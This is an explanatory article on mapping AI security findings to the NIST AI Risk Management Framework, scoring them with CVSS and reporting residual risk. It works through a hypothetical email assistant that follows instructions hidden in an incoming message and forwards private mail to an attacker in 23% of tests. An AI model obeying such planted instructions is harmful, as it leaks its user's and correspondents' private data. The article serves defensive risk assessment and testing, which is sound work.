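# Mapping AI security findings to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and reporting residual risk

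## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the place of security in it

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary US guide to identifying and handling the risks of artificial intelligence systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. Organisations that test their AI systems for security weaknesses use the framework to sort the findings, decide what to do about them, and record the residual risk, which is the risk that remains afterwards.

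NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. It sets technical standards and does not regulate (Betancourt, 2026, *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*), so NIST does not require companies to follow the AI RMF. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts before it settled the text. The framework is meant for organisations of any size in any sector, whether they build AI systems or only use them.

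Voluntary guidance can still be influential. Before the AI RMF's release, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, expected it to have a large influence on de facto standards even without a mandate. Betancourt, writing for the law firm Goodwin Procter about NIST's cybersecurity guidance, observes that customers, investors and regulators tend to view organisations that align with it as more secure. That perception does not show that they are more secure. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, NIST warns that using the AI RMF alone will not produce the accountability, culture and incentives that effective risk management needs.

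### Risk as likelihood and harm

In a hypothetical case, an office email assistant can read an employee's mailbox and send mail on her behalf. An attacker sends her a message with instructions hidden in the text. The assistant follows them as though she had given them and forwards private mail to the attacker. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attack works in 46 of 200 test attempts.

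NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. For harmful events, it describes risk as a function of the event's likelihood and the harm that would follow, but it does not specify the function. An organisation may therefore multiply the two values or place them on a grid of high, medium and low.

The test on the email assistant gives only part of one of the two quantities, the probability of harm. In the test, 46 of 200 attempts succeeded, so a single attempt has a 23% chance of working under test conditions. The chance that the company loses mail next month also depends on how many attackers try. If ten such messages arrive, and each succeeds independently at the tested rate, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.77¹⁰, or about 93%. If none arrive, it is zero. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since an attacker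 can learn from a failure. NIST also cautions that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in actual use.

The test does not measure the size of the harm, so a forwarded lunch invitation and a forwarded draft of a merger agreement each count as one success. NIST also includes harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment, so a company that counts only its own losses leaves out the people whose messages were in the mailbox. NIST adds that a risk nobody has managed to measure should not be assumed to be either low or high.

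### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the framework's activities into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. These divide into 19 categories, which divide further into 72 numbered subcategories. Each subcategory describes, usually in a single sentence, the outcome once an organisation has done the work.

Govern concerns the organisation more than any one system. It covers policies, training, lines of responsibility and the attitude of senior management. Under Govern 4.3, the organisation should have practices that enable testing AI, identifying incidents and sharing information. Govern also covers the authority and budget that allowed somebody at the company with the email assistant to order 200 attacks on it.

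In the Map function, an organisation establishes what a system is for, what it contains and whom it could affect. Under Map 4.2, it should identify and document the internal risk controls for the system's components, including third-party AI technology. For example, a company that rents the language model behind its assistant would document the safeguards around that model. NIST expects the organisation to learn enough from this mapping to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead with the system.

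Measure is the testing function. NIST wants systems tested before deployment and regularly during operation, with measures of uncertainty attached to the results, and it favours assessors who did not build the system. Under Measure 2.7, the organisation should evaluate and document the system's security and resilience, so the figure of 46 in 200 belongs there. The company has to set its own test method, minimum number of attempts and pass mark, because Measure 2.7 does not specify them.

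In Manage, the organisation uses the results to decide which risks to treat first and how to respond to them, and it records the residual risk (Manage 1.4). Under Manage 4.1, the organisation puts in place a plan for monitoring the system after deployment that includes incident response, recovery and change management. For the assistant, that might mean a log of outgoing mail and a person who can switch off the sending function.

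Measure 2.7 is the only one of the 72 subcategories that mentions security. Many others are relevant to security, including the three examples from Govern, Map and Manage, but a security team has to make that connection itself.

NIST states that the actions in the Core are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order. It expects most users to put governance in place, turn to Map, and then go back and forth between the functions. An organisation may also choose only some of the subcategories, which makes the framework usable by a firm of twenty people. Two companies can therefore both truthfully say they use the AI RMF even if one has spent months attacking its own systems and the other has only written a policy.

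### The Playbook and the Generative AI Profile

Because the subcategories are so brief, NIST publishes a companion, the AI RMF Playbook, that suggests actions for each of them. These suggestions are also voluntary. NIST describes the Playbook as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full, and says organisations may use as many or as few suggestions as suit them. An auditor who marks a company down for skipping a Playbook action is therefore applying a standard that NIST did not set, though the auditor may have good reason to if the company has nothing better in its place.

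A NIST profile applies a framework to one technology, sector or use. The most important profile for the AI RMF so far is the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), released in final form on 26 July 2024. It covers systems that produce text, images and other content, including the email assistant. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's main web page, describes the profile as an aid to identifying risks unique to generative AI and a source of proposed actions. In an earlier copy of that page, NIST (2025) explained that it had developed the profile partly to fulfil an executive order of 30 October 2023. NIST has since removed that explanation from the page but kept the profile.

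The profile's suggested actions mostly address four considerations: governance, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from), testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. The public working group that contributed to the profile limited itself to these four, according to the text reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, and NIST planned to add further subcategories and risks in later revisions. If the profile has no action for a subcategory, a security team should therefore not infer that generative AI raises no problem there. NIST is also planning a profile for operators of critical infrastructure, which was still at the concept note stage in April 2026.

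### What "secure and resilient" means

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the third chapter of NIST's framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, including safety, fairness, privacy, and being "secure and resilient". A system is secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three classic aims of computer security, through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. In such a system, outsiders cannot read the data, nobody can tamper with it, and the system works when people need it. A resilient system withstands unexpected events or changes, or at least fails safely and gradually. NIST's definition of security includes resilience, along with the means to avoid, protect against, respond to and recover from attacks.

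The email assistant fits this definition, though somewhat awkwardly, because the attacker never breaks into anything. The assistant already had permission to read the mailbox and send mail, and it used that permission for the wrong person. The words "and use" cover this failure better than "access" does, and the loss of confidentiality is clear. Prompt injection is not among the common concerns that NIST named in 2023, which were adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err), data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from) and the theft of models or training data. But NIST did not present that list as complete, and its account of resilience includes adversarial use of a model.

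Security does not take priority over the other characteristics. NIST considers a highly secure but unfair system undesirable, and expects organisations to weigh the characteristics against each other in context. The chapter contains little guidance on how to secure a system beyond a pointer to two other NIST frameworks.

Appendix B of the framework, "How AI Risks Differ from Traditional Software Risks", explains why AI needs its own framework. lmodel, a project that expresses the AI RMF as a data schema, lists data quality, model drift, opacity and scale as examples of risks the appendix treats as new or increased. Drift is the gradual change in a model's performance as conditions diverge from those it was trained for. The framework's *Executive Summary* (2023) gives similar reasons. Training data can change over time, sometimes unexpectedly, in ways that alter how a system behaves. AI systems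 and their settings are often so complex that failures are hard to detect. Much of the risk also depends on who operates the system and around whom.

NIST lists the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its data, and the security of the underlying software and hardware, among the concerns that AI shares with other software. OODA Loop's *NIST's AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries* reports that NIST computer scientist Victoria Pillitteri went further at a NIST workshop, describing AI systems as in many ways "just smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra".

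For the email assistant, both views seem right about different parts. Its permission to send mail outside the company is an ordinary software setting that an administrator can withdraw. The "little bit extra" is that the assistant receives its instructions in the same form as the material it reads, and that the same attack may work one time and fail the next. A conventional bug can usually be reproduced at will once it is understood, but this one shows up in 23% of attempts, so a tester who tried it only twice would more likely than not have missed it.

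### Three frameworks with similar names

NIST had a Risk Management Framework long before it had one for AI. The older framework (RMF), published as Special Publication 800-37, is a process for managing security and privacy risk in information systems, especially federal ones. NIST Mapper's *NIST Publication Catalog*, an unofficial index, dates the second revision to December 2018 and describes seven steps, including categorising a system and selecting controls (specific safeguards) for it. That revision added the "Prepare" step, as PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reported when the final draft came out.

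The Cybersecurity Framework is different again. It describes the cybersecurity outcomes an organisation should aim for across all its technology. NIST finalised version 2.0 in 2024 and, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026) recounts, added a Govern function to the existing five. The AI RMF has a Govern function as well, which does not help. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* puts the difference in terms of aims: cybersecurity outcomes in one case, the trustworthiness of AI in the other. (The draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and is not a profile of the AI RMF.)

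| Framework | Subject | Structure | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Trustworthiness of AI systems, with security as one part | Four functions: Govern, Map, Measure, Manage | 1.0, January 2023 |
| Risk Management Framework (SP 800-37) | Security and privacy of information systems | Seven steps, from preparation onward | Revision 2, December 2018 |
| Cybersecurity Framework | Cybersecurity of a whole organisation | Six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond, Recover | 2.0, 2024 |

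A federal agency that ran the email assistant might use all three: SP 800-37 to choose and check the assistant's safeguards, the Cybersecurity Framework to assess whether its staff would notice mail being stolen, and the AI RMF to consider whether the assistant should send mail at all. Reports need to name the framework because "the RMF" could mean SP 800-37 or the AI RMF, and both the Cybersecurity Framework and the AI RMF have a Govern function.

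### The text in December 2026

Version 1.0 is still the current text, and NIST is revising it. According to the notice on NIST's copy of the *Executive Summary*, the revision stems from the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. No draft of the revision appears to be public as of early December 2026. NIST has said it will update the Playbook only after it updates the framework.

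The numbering rule in the 2023 document helps readers judge reports of a new version. A minor revision would become 1.1, and a major one would change the first number. NIST promised to log every change in a version control table and expected to hold a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028. It is safer not to rely on an article that describes a finished version 1.1 or 2.0 without linking to that version on NIST's site.

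US agencies now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" under an executive order of September 2026, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. This is why NIST uses "SI" in the title of its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Existing documents such as the AI RMF can keep their names.

The deletions in the Action Plan leave the wording of Measure 2.7 and the other security-related subcategories described above unchanged, but they could change the subcategory numbers that security records cite. Govern 3 covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. If NIST deleted it and renumbered the categories that follow, the current Govern 4.3, on testing and incidents, would become Govern 3.3, and older records that cite Govern 4.3 would point to the wrong outcome. NIST may well avoid this by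 leaving the number vacant. Until the new text appears, a simple precaution is to write "AI RMF 1.0" beside each subcategory that a security record cites.

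## What counts as a security finding in an AI system

A security finding is a recorded observation, backed by evidence, that someone can make a system fail or misuse it in a stated way. The AI RMF does not define "finding", a term that comes from auditing and security testing. For the email assistant, the finding is the written record of the test in which 46 of 200 attacks succeeded.

A vulnerability is the underlying flaw, which exists whether or not anyone has tested for it. Here, the assistant can mistake text in a message for a request from its user, and it can send mail outside the company without anyone checking. An incident is harm or a breach that has already happened. If the testers used a mailbox of dummy messages, their test was not an incident, but if the logs show that the assistant also forwarded real mail to a stranger in August, that was one, and the company may have to notify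 people. Risk depends on where the company uses the assistant. The same finding matters little for a mailbox that receives only newsletters but a great deal for the mailbox of a team negotiating a merger.

Evidence matters more than it used to, because AI has made plausible reports easy to write. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security firm JFrog checked 55 vulnerabilities from a single code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws had still reached the US government's official database. The CVE Program (2026), which runs the international list of publicly disclosed software flaws, held a forum in July 2026 where participants complained of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated reports. Speakers asked for short reports with enough proof for the recipient to reproduce the problem.

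### The email assistant's finding as a record

A usable record of the invented finding could be as short as this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The assistant's mail-reading and mail-sending functions, running on a rented language model |
| Access the attacker needs | Ability to send the employee an email; no account, password or click |
| Effect | The assistant forwards private mail to an outside address |
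| Attempts and successes | 200 attempts, 46 successes (23%) |
| Model version | The supplier's release of 1 September 2026 |
| Date of test | 12 October 2026 |

It is easy to name only the model in the component field. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red teaming (testing in which people try to make a system misbehave) concentrates on individual models and neglects the systems around them. For example, "The model is vulnerable to prompt injection" would be true of many products, and it would leave out the permission to send mail, without which this attack could not leak anything.

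The testers should attach the messages they used and report how many of the 200 attempts used each one. Suppose they sent ten messages twenty times each. The 46 successes could come from ten messages that each worked occasionally, or from two that worked every time and six successes among the rest. In the second case, an attacker who found those two messages would succeed far more than 23% of the time.

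### How it differs from a software bug

An ordinary bug usually has a fixed cause in code that somebody can correct, but the finding on the assistant is the rate at which the messages work on a particular model release. The supplier can replace the model without the company changing any of its own code, and the same messages might then work 5% of the time, or 60%. A finding that the company has closed can therefore return when the model changes.

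The company also cannot repair the model, which it only rents, and even the supplier may be unable to repair it completely. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the standard entry for this weakness, explains that language models treat all instructions as legitimate, so they often cannot distinguish malicious ones. The entry is classified under command injection, an old family of software flaws in which a program treats data as commands. Programmers can often prevent the older flaws by passing commands and data through separate channels, which a language model lacks.

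A working group on AI stressed in draft guidance presented to the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA agrees, though it publishes models and so has an interest in where the blame falls. The working group seems right about what can be done for the email assistant, because the company can decide what the assistant may do after reading a forged instruction, even though it cannot teach the model to recognise one.

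### Names for the attack and the weakness

Security teams label findings using shared vocabularies so that they can search and compare them. These vocabularies classify different things, so one finding can correctly have a label from each.

NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, lists attackers' tactics and techniques and the measures that counter them. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) points out that ATLAS is not an assessment method, and that an organisation must work out for itself how its evidence relates to each technique. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes lists of the main risks in AI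 applications. Its list for language models includes prompt injection and data poisoning, as the security vendor Zafran notes in *No CVE, No Problem*.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), also from MITRE, classifies flaws in products. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines CWE-1427 as a flaw in which a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. CWE-1426 covers products that do not adequately check a generative model's output.

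| Vocabulary | What it classifies | Label for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks, by goal, access, knowledge and stage | Indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques | Indirect prompt injection, followed by exfiltration |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | Common risks in applications | Prompt injection; excessive agency |
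| CWE | Weaknesses in products | CWE-1427; CWE-1426 |

"Indirect" means that the attacker plants the text in something the model will read instead of sending it to the model directly. "Excessive agency" is OWASP's term for giving an AI system more power to act than its job requires. The CWE labels are probably the most useful to a team that has to fix the assistant, because CWE-1427 covers the way incoming mail enters the prompt and CWE-1426 covers the missing check on outgoing mail. ATLAS is more helpful to people planning the next test. None of the labels include how often the attack works, so a finding with a 23% success rate and one with a 0.1% rate can look identical in a list sorted by technique.

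### Scoring severity

The usual severity score for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 appeared in 2023, but version 3.1 is still widely used and is simple enough to calculate by hand. The scorer chooses a value for each of several properties, and each value has a fixed weight.

For the email assistant, the attack arrives over a network (0.85), has low complexity (0.77), and needs no privileges (0.85) and no action by the user (0.85). The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56). To keep the sum simple, assume no loss of integrity or availability and no effect beyond the system's own security boundary. Then:

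- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60
- Base score = 3.89 + 3.60 = 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5, or "high"

This calculation doesn't include the 23% success rate. The nearest property is attack complexity, which CVSS treats as high when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A scorer could argue that the model's randomness is such a condition, which would lower the weight from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score to 5.9, or "medium". Another scorer could reply that the attacker only has to send more email, which costs almost nothing. The second argument is better here, but two competent scorers could still give the same finding different severity ratings. Neither score would change if the success rate fell to 2 in 200, so the company could not use the base score to tell whether a fix had helped.

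CVSS handles the difference between mailboxes better, because its optional environmental metrics let an organisation state how much confidentiality matters to it. If attack complexity is rated low, the score becomes 5.7 for the newsletter mailbox and 9.3, or "critical", for the merger team's.

Several groups have tried to build scores that suit AI better. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) builds on CVSS and adds factors for AI agents, such as how much they do unsupervised and which tools they can use. That would at least bring the assistant's sending permission into the score. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It criticizes the AI RMF for providing no method for quantifying risk, and proposes one that draws on more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents, sorted into 29 groups of vulnerability. A CORTEX score starts from likelihood multiplied by impact,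 on a curve that gives extra weight to severe outcomes. Modifiers then adjust it for context, governance, technical exposure, deployment and residual risk, and a simulation estimates how far the result might vary.

CORTEX includes likelihood in its score, which suits a finding that is a rate. But the composite score also depends on the quality of the organisation's governance, so the same flaw in an identical assistant could score differently at two companies. The paper's account of the AI RMF also needs checking, because one passage lists five functions, including "Monitor" and "Document", while the framework has four and includes neither of these.

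Huang and colleagues do not use probability. Their method inspects evidence such as configuration files and scan reports, scores each safeguard from 0 to 3, and derives separate levels for how feasible each ATLAS technique is and how much damage it would do. In one of the five open-source projects they tested, raising a chosen set of safeguards to the top score cut a summary index from 324 to 266, but the worst single technique stayed as feasible as before because other safeguards were still missing. The fall is weak evidence of better security, since the researchers raised the inputs themselves and designed the method so that stronger safeguards could never worsen the result. It does show that an improving total can conceal a technique that is still feasible. The method also provides no way to include a test result like 46 in 200.

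For now, a sensible record includes a CVSS score, because other people's tools use these scores, along with the choices behind the score and the attack success rate.

### Identifiers and the National Vulnerability Database

A finding does not automatically receive a public identifier. Vulnerabilities on the CVE list each have one, such as CVE-2026-96893, so that everyone can refer to a flaw by the same name. By NVIDIA's account of CVE policy, the flaw must be a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. When Microsoft (2023) added AI categories to its own classification, it similarly said that being able to insert text into a prompt is not a vulnerability in itself. The assistant's leak of private mail meets the CVE test as NVIDIA describes it. But if the company built the assistant only for its own staff, outsiders have little use for an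 identifier, and the finding will probably stay in the company's records.

Prompt injection flaws in commercial products receive vulnerability identifiers. GCVE lists 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, including CVE-2026-96893, which GitLab published in October 2026. That entry names the affected versions of GitLab's software, so customers can check whether they need the update. This small count probably understates the problem, because it includes only flaws that somebody has disclosed and labelled CWE-1427. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had to build an AI classifier to separate attacks on AI from supply-chain flaws and ordinary bugs among CVEs.

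The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, copies every published CVE entry. Its analysts used to aim to add a severity score and a list of affected products to all of them. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and on 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped trying to cover everything. According to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), a flaw now gets priority if it meets any of these conditions:

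- it is in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited;
- it affects software that the federal government uses;
- it affects critical software, a category that includes operating systems, web browsers and remote access tools.

NIST's notice contains no separate rule for AI. A flaw in a commercial email assistant would get priority if a federal agency used the product, but not because prompt injection is new or hard to fix. Otherwise the entry would still appear, with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST's *Vulnerability Status* says this can mean that the flaw is out of scope or that NIST lacks the resources, so the status doesn't mean the flaw is harmless. Users can email NIST to request an analysis.

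NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the body that issued the identifier has provided one. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, that body is often the product's supplier. A customer may therefore see only the supplier's judgment of whether a 23% success rate means high or low complexity.

These arrangements may change. In August 2026, NIST published 30 questions about modernising the National Vulnerability Database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). The questions included whether current identifiers and severity scores are sufficient for an AI-driven environment (ANSI, 2026, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*). Comments closed on 13 October.

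### Hard cases

Suppose a tester uses a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, to make a shop's chatbot explain how to pick a lock. The same information is available in library books. No confidential information has leaked, so by NVIDIA's account the case would not qualify for a CVE identifier. It is still a finding if the shop had decided that the chatbot must refuse such requests, because the tester has shown that the refusal can fail. The severity is low as long as the chatbot can't disclose anything more harmful. If the shop later connects it to customer accounts, the finding is worth reassessing.

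Suppose the email assistant confuses two colleagues with similar names and sends a salary list to the wrong one. Huang and colleagues would call this a safety failure because nobody attacked the assistant, and they reserve "security" for deliberate hostile action. The company should still record it, because the AI RMF covers both kinds of failure and the people on the list have lost their privacy either way. The security team should then check whether an outsider could cause the same mistake on purpose, for instance by choosing a display name close to a colleague's. If so, there is also a security finding.

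An attack that worked once in 1,000 tries is a finding if the testers can confirm that it really succeeded and that nobody misread a log. They also need to consider how much effort each attempt takes and whether failures would be detected. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and attempts succeed independently, an attacker who sends one message to each of 1,000 employees has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The same rate would matter much less if each attempt took a week to prepare or every failure set off an alarm.

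## How a finding is mapped to the framework

Mapping a finding to the AI RMF means stating which of the framework's outcomes the finding relates to, and how. Many reports don't explain how. "Mapped to the NIST AI RMF" on the cover of a report on the email assistant could mean any of three things.

The author may have labeled the finding, for example with "Measure 2.7" in the margin. Readers can then see that it concerns security, and the company can count its security findings at the end of the year.

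The author may instead mean that the finding helps to show whether the company has achieved an outcome. Under Map 4.2, for example, the company should have identified and documented the risk controls for each component of the assistant. The testers found that nothing checks outgoing mail, and no company document mentions the gap. The finding is therefore evidence that the company has not achieved Map 4.2.

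Or the author may be claiming that an outcome gives the company a reason to act. Under Manage 4.1, the company should have a plan for monitoring the assistant in use, so it should start logging the mail the assistant sends.

Only the claims about evidence and action can guide a fix. An engineer who reads that nobody documented the missing check knows where to look, and one who reads "keep a log" knows what to do. The label "Measure 2.7" only identifies the finding as a security problem, which the engineer already knows. Colleagues can also disprove a claim about evidence or action if it is wrong, for example by producing a document on the missing check.

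NIST wrote the subcategories as outcomes, and pursuing them is voluntary. Manage 4.1 does not mention logs of outgoing mail. The company's log is one way to achieve the outcome, and having someone review a sample of sent mail every day might work just as well. An action claim that says "NIST requires a log" is therefore wrong.

### The email assistant, line by line

The mapping below uses twelve of the 72 subcategories. The facts about the company are invented, like the finding itself.

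The company starts with Map 1.1, under which it should document the assistant's context, including its purpose, users and assumptions. The company described the assistant as acting on requests from the employee who owns the mailbox. That assumption failed in 46 of 200 test attempts, so the description needs correcting even if nobody ever attacks the company.

Map 4.1 covers the technology and legal risks of the assistant's components, including third-party software and data. The company had listed the rented model but not incoming mail, which is third-party data and the only component an attacker can write. For Map 4.2, the company has the supplier's description of the safeguards around the model on file, but nothing about its own sending function.

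Under Map 5.1, the company should next record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified. NIST suggests drawing on sources such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and "other data", which can include a test result. For likelihood, the company enters 23% per attempt under test conditions and marks the expected number of attempts per month as unknown. For magnitude, it rates the merger team's mailboxes high and most of the others moderate.

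Measure 2.7 covers security testing. The company ran 200 attacks and recorded the results, so the finding is evidence that it has at least partly achieved Measure 2.7, even though the assistant did badly. The finding would have counted the same if none of the attacks had succeeded. Under Measure 2.6, which covers safety, the organisation should also demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. NIST set no such condition for security, so "Measure 2.7: achieved" does not mean that the assistant is secure. The company can prevent that misreading by printing the attack success rate next to the label.

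Under Measure 3.1, the company should have people and documents to track the risk over time, so it records the finding and a date for the next test in its risk register, a running list of known risks.

The company then decides which risks to treat first, based on impact, likelihood and available resources (Manage 1.2). It puts this one first because the attacker needs only an email address and some of the mailboxes hold very sensitive material. Under Manage 1.3, it should plan and document a response to each high-priority risk, and NIST lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as options. The company chooses to mitigate and records why it did not avoid the risk, which would have meant removing the sending function.

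Two easily confused subcategories concern the rented model. Manage 3.1 covers monitoring risks from third-party resources, so somebody at the company has to read the supplier's security notices and watch for changes to its safeguards. Manage 3.2 covers monitoring the pre-trained model itself, which here means repeating the 200 attempts whenever the supplier releases a new version. The repeated attempts are needed because a supplier might publish no notice about a release on which the same messages work twice as often.

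Manage 4.1 adds a log of outgoing mail, a person to read the log, and a way for employees to report messages they did not send.

By now the mapping has produced work for the product team that built the assistant, the IT staff who run the mail system, the security testers and the purchasing department. Under Govern 2.1, the company should have documented who is responsible for what, but it finds that nobody owns the assistant's permission to send mail. The product team thought IT had approved the permission, and IT thought it came with the product.

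| Subcategory | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 (context) | Evidence: not achieved | The description assumes that only the employee gives instructions |
| Map 4.1 (component risks) | Evidence: partly achieved | The component list includes the model but not incoming mail |
| Map 4.2 (component controls) | Evidence: not achieved | No document covers the sending function, which has no check |
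| Map 5.1 (impact) | Action: record likelihood and magnitude | The test gives a rate per attempt; the harm depends on the mailbox |
| Measure 2.7 (security test) | Evidence: partly achieved | The company tested one kind of attack and did not test recovery |
| Measure 3.1 (tracking) | Action: enter in the risk register and set a retest date | The rate holds for one model release |
| Manage 1.2 (priority) | Action: treat first | The attack is cheap and some mailboxes are very sensitive |
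| Manage 1.3 (response) | Action: plan and document the mitigation | The company has given the risk high priority |
| Manage 3.1 (third parties) | Action: follow the supplier's notices | The supplier can change its safeguards |
| Manage 3.2 (pre-trained model) | Action: repeat the test on each release | A new model may be easier to fool |
| Manage 4.1 (monitoring) | Action: log outgoing mail and name a reader | The test cannot reveal attacks on real mailboxes |
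| Govern 2.1 (ownership) | Evidence: not achieved | No team owns the permission to send mail |

Other subcategories could reasonably be included, such as Measure 2.10 on privacy risk and Manage 2.4 on switching a system off. But a complete mapping is rarely worth the effort. A company with 50 findings would have to make 3,600 judgments to compare each finding with all 72 subcategories. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) warns that mapping tenuous relationships produces so many entries that they lose their value, and recommends mapping only the strongest direct relationships.

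### Mapping one document to another

That guide, which NIST published as IR 8477, is mainly about mapping documents to each other rather than mapping findings to a framework. Companies often follow several frameworks and need these mappings to know how far work done for one counts towards another. The same confusion over what "mapped" means arises there.

The simplest kind of mapping is a crosswalk, a table that pairs items from two documents and records only that they are related. Scarfone and colleagues point out that a crosswalk does not show whether the two items are equivalent, whether one helps to achieve the other, or whether they merely overlap. They consider crosswalks suitable for pointing people to further reading, or as a first draft of a more detailed mapping.

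Pairing items from two frameworks can establish little about security testing. A crosswalk on NIST's site relates the AI RMF to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It lists seven ISO items beside Measure 2.7, on subjects that include data for development, roles, the impact assessment process and design documentation. None of them is a security test. The ISO item closest to one, on verification and validation, is listed beside Measure 2.6 but not Measure 2.7. A company could therefore do everything in the seven items without testing its email assistant against attacks.

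IR 8477 offers a more exact method, borrowed from set theory. The mapper treats each item as a set of content and chooses one of five relations between the two sets. The examples in this table come from the Secure Controls Framework (SCF), a catalogue of security controls, except the "superset" row, which comes from NIST's mapping of its Cybersecurity Framework to its Privacy Framework.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | A | B | Strength |
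|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Same content, though perhaps not the same words | Measure 2.7 | SCF AAT-10.5, security and resilience assessment | 10 |
| Subset of | B contains all of A and more | Govern 2.1 | SCF AAT-01, AI governance | 10 |
| Superset of | A contains all of B and more | Managing and protecting physical access to assets | Managing physical access to data and devices | None given |
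| Intersects with | They overlap, but each has content that the other lacks | Map 5.1 | SCF AAT-07.2, likelihood and impact analysis | 5 |
| No relationship | No overlap | The Generative AI Profile's action on listing known issues in an AI inventory | No SCF control | 0 |

The mapper must also give a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the words), semantic (comparing the meanings) or functional (comparing the results of carrying the items out). The choice of rationale can change the result. For example, one item in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework covers identities and credentials for authorised "users", while its counterpart in the Privacy Framework has "individuals" and a slightly different word order. The two only intersect when compared word for word, but NIST rates them equal when compared by meaning.

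Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) applies this method to the whole AI RMF and uses the functional rationale throughout. It adds a strength score, which IR 8477 does not define. In this mapping, "equal" and "subset of" always score 10, while "intersects with" scores 3, 5 or 8, so the score adds information only for "intersects with" relationships. No row has a written reason for its score, although Scarfone and colleagues recommend documenting the rationale for each relationship.

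Some of the "equal" rows overstate the match. Under AAT-10.5, an organisation evaluates the security and resilience of AI it is about to deploy, and under Measure 2.7 it also documents the evaluation. If the testers had run their 200 attacks and kept no notes, the company would have met AAT-10.5 but not Measure 2.7. The mapping also rates Manage 1.3 equal to RSK-06.1, with a strength of 10. But RSK-06.1 is about making sure people remediate findings, whereas Manage 1.3 is about planning a response, which can be to accept the risk. A company could achieve Manage 1.3 by signing a document that accepts the email assistant's flaw, without remediating it.

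These relations are assertions. NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* defines a relationship as the comparison that the mapping's developer "asserts". Secure Controls Framework mapped the AI RMF to its own catalogue, so the publisher judged how well its own product matches NIST's text. That is normal practice, and the publisher probably knows the catalogue better than anyone else, but a customer should still read both texts before relying on a score of 10.

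Another of the guide's methods is more helpful for deciding what to do about a finding. It records whether and how one item "supports" another. A supporting item can be an example of how to achieve the other, an integral part of it, or something that must come before it. Scarfone and colleagues designed these terms for documents, but a security team can also use them for findings. For the email assistant, the log of outgoing mail is an example of how to achieve Manage 4.1, so the company could achieve it another way. Writing down the test result is integral to Measure 2.7. An estimate of impact and likelihood must come before Manage 1.2, because the company cannot rank risks by quantities it has not estimated.

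### Chains of mappings

A company may have one mapping from its findings to the AI RMF and another from the AI RMF to a control catalogue. Joining them to map findings directly to controls works only for some types of relation between the mapped items.

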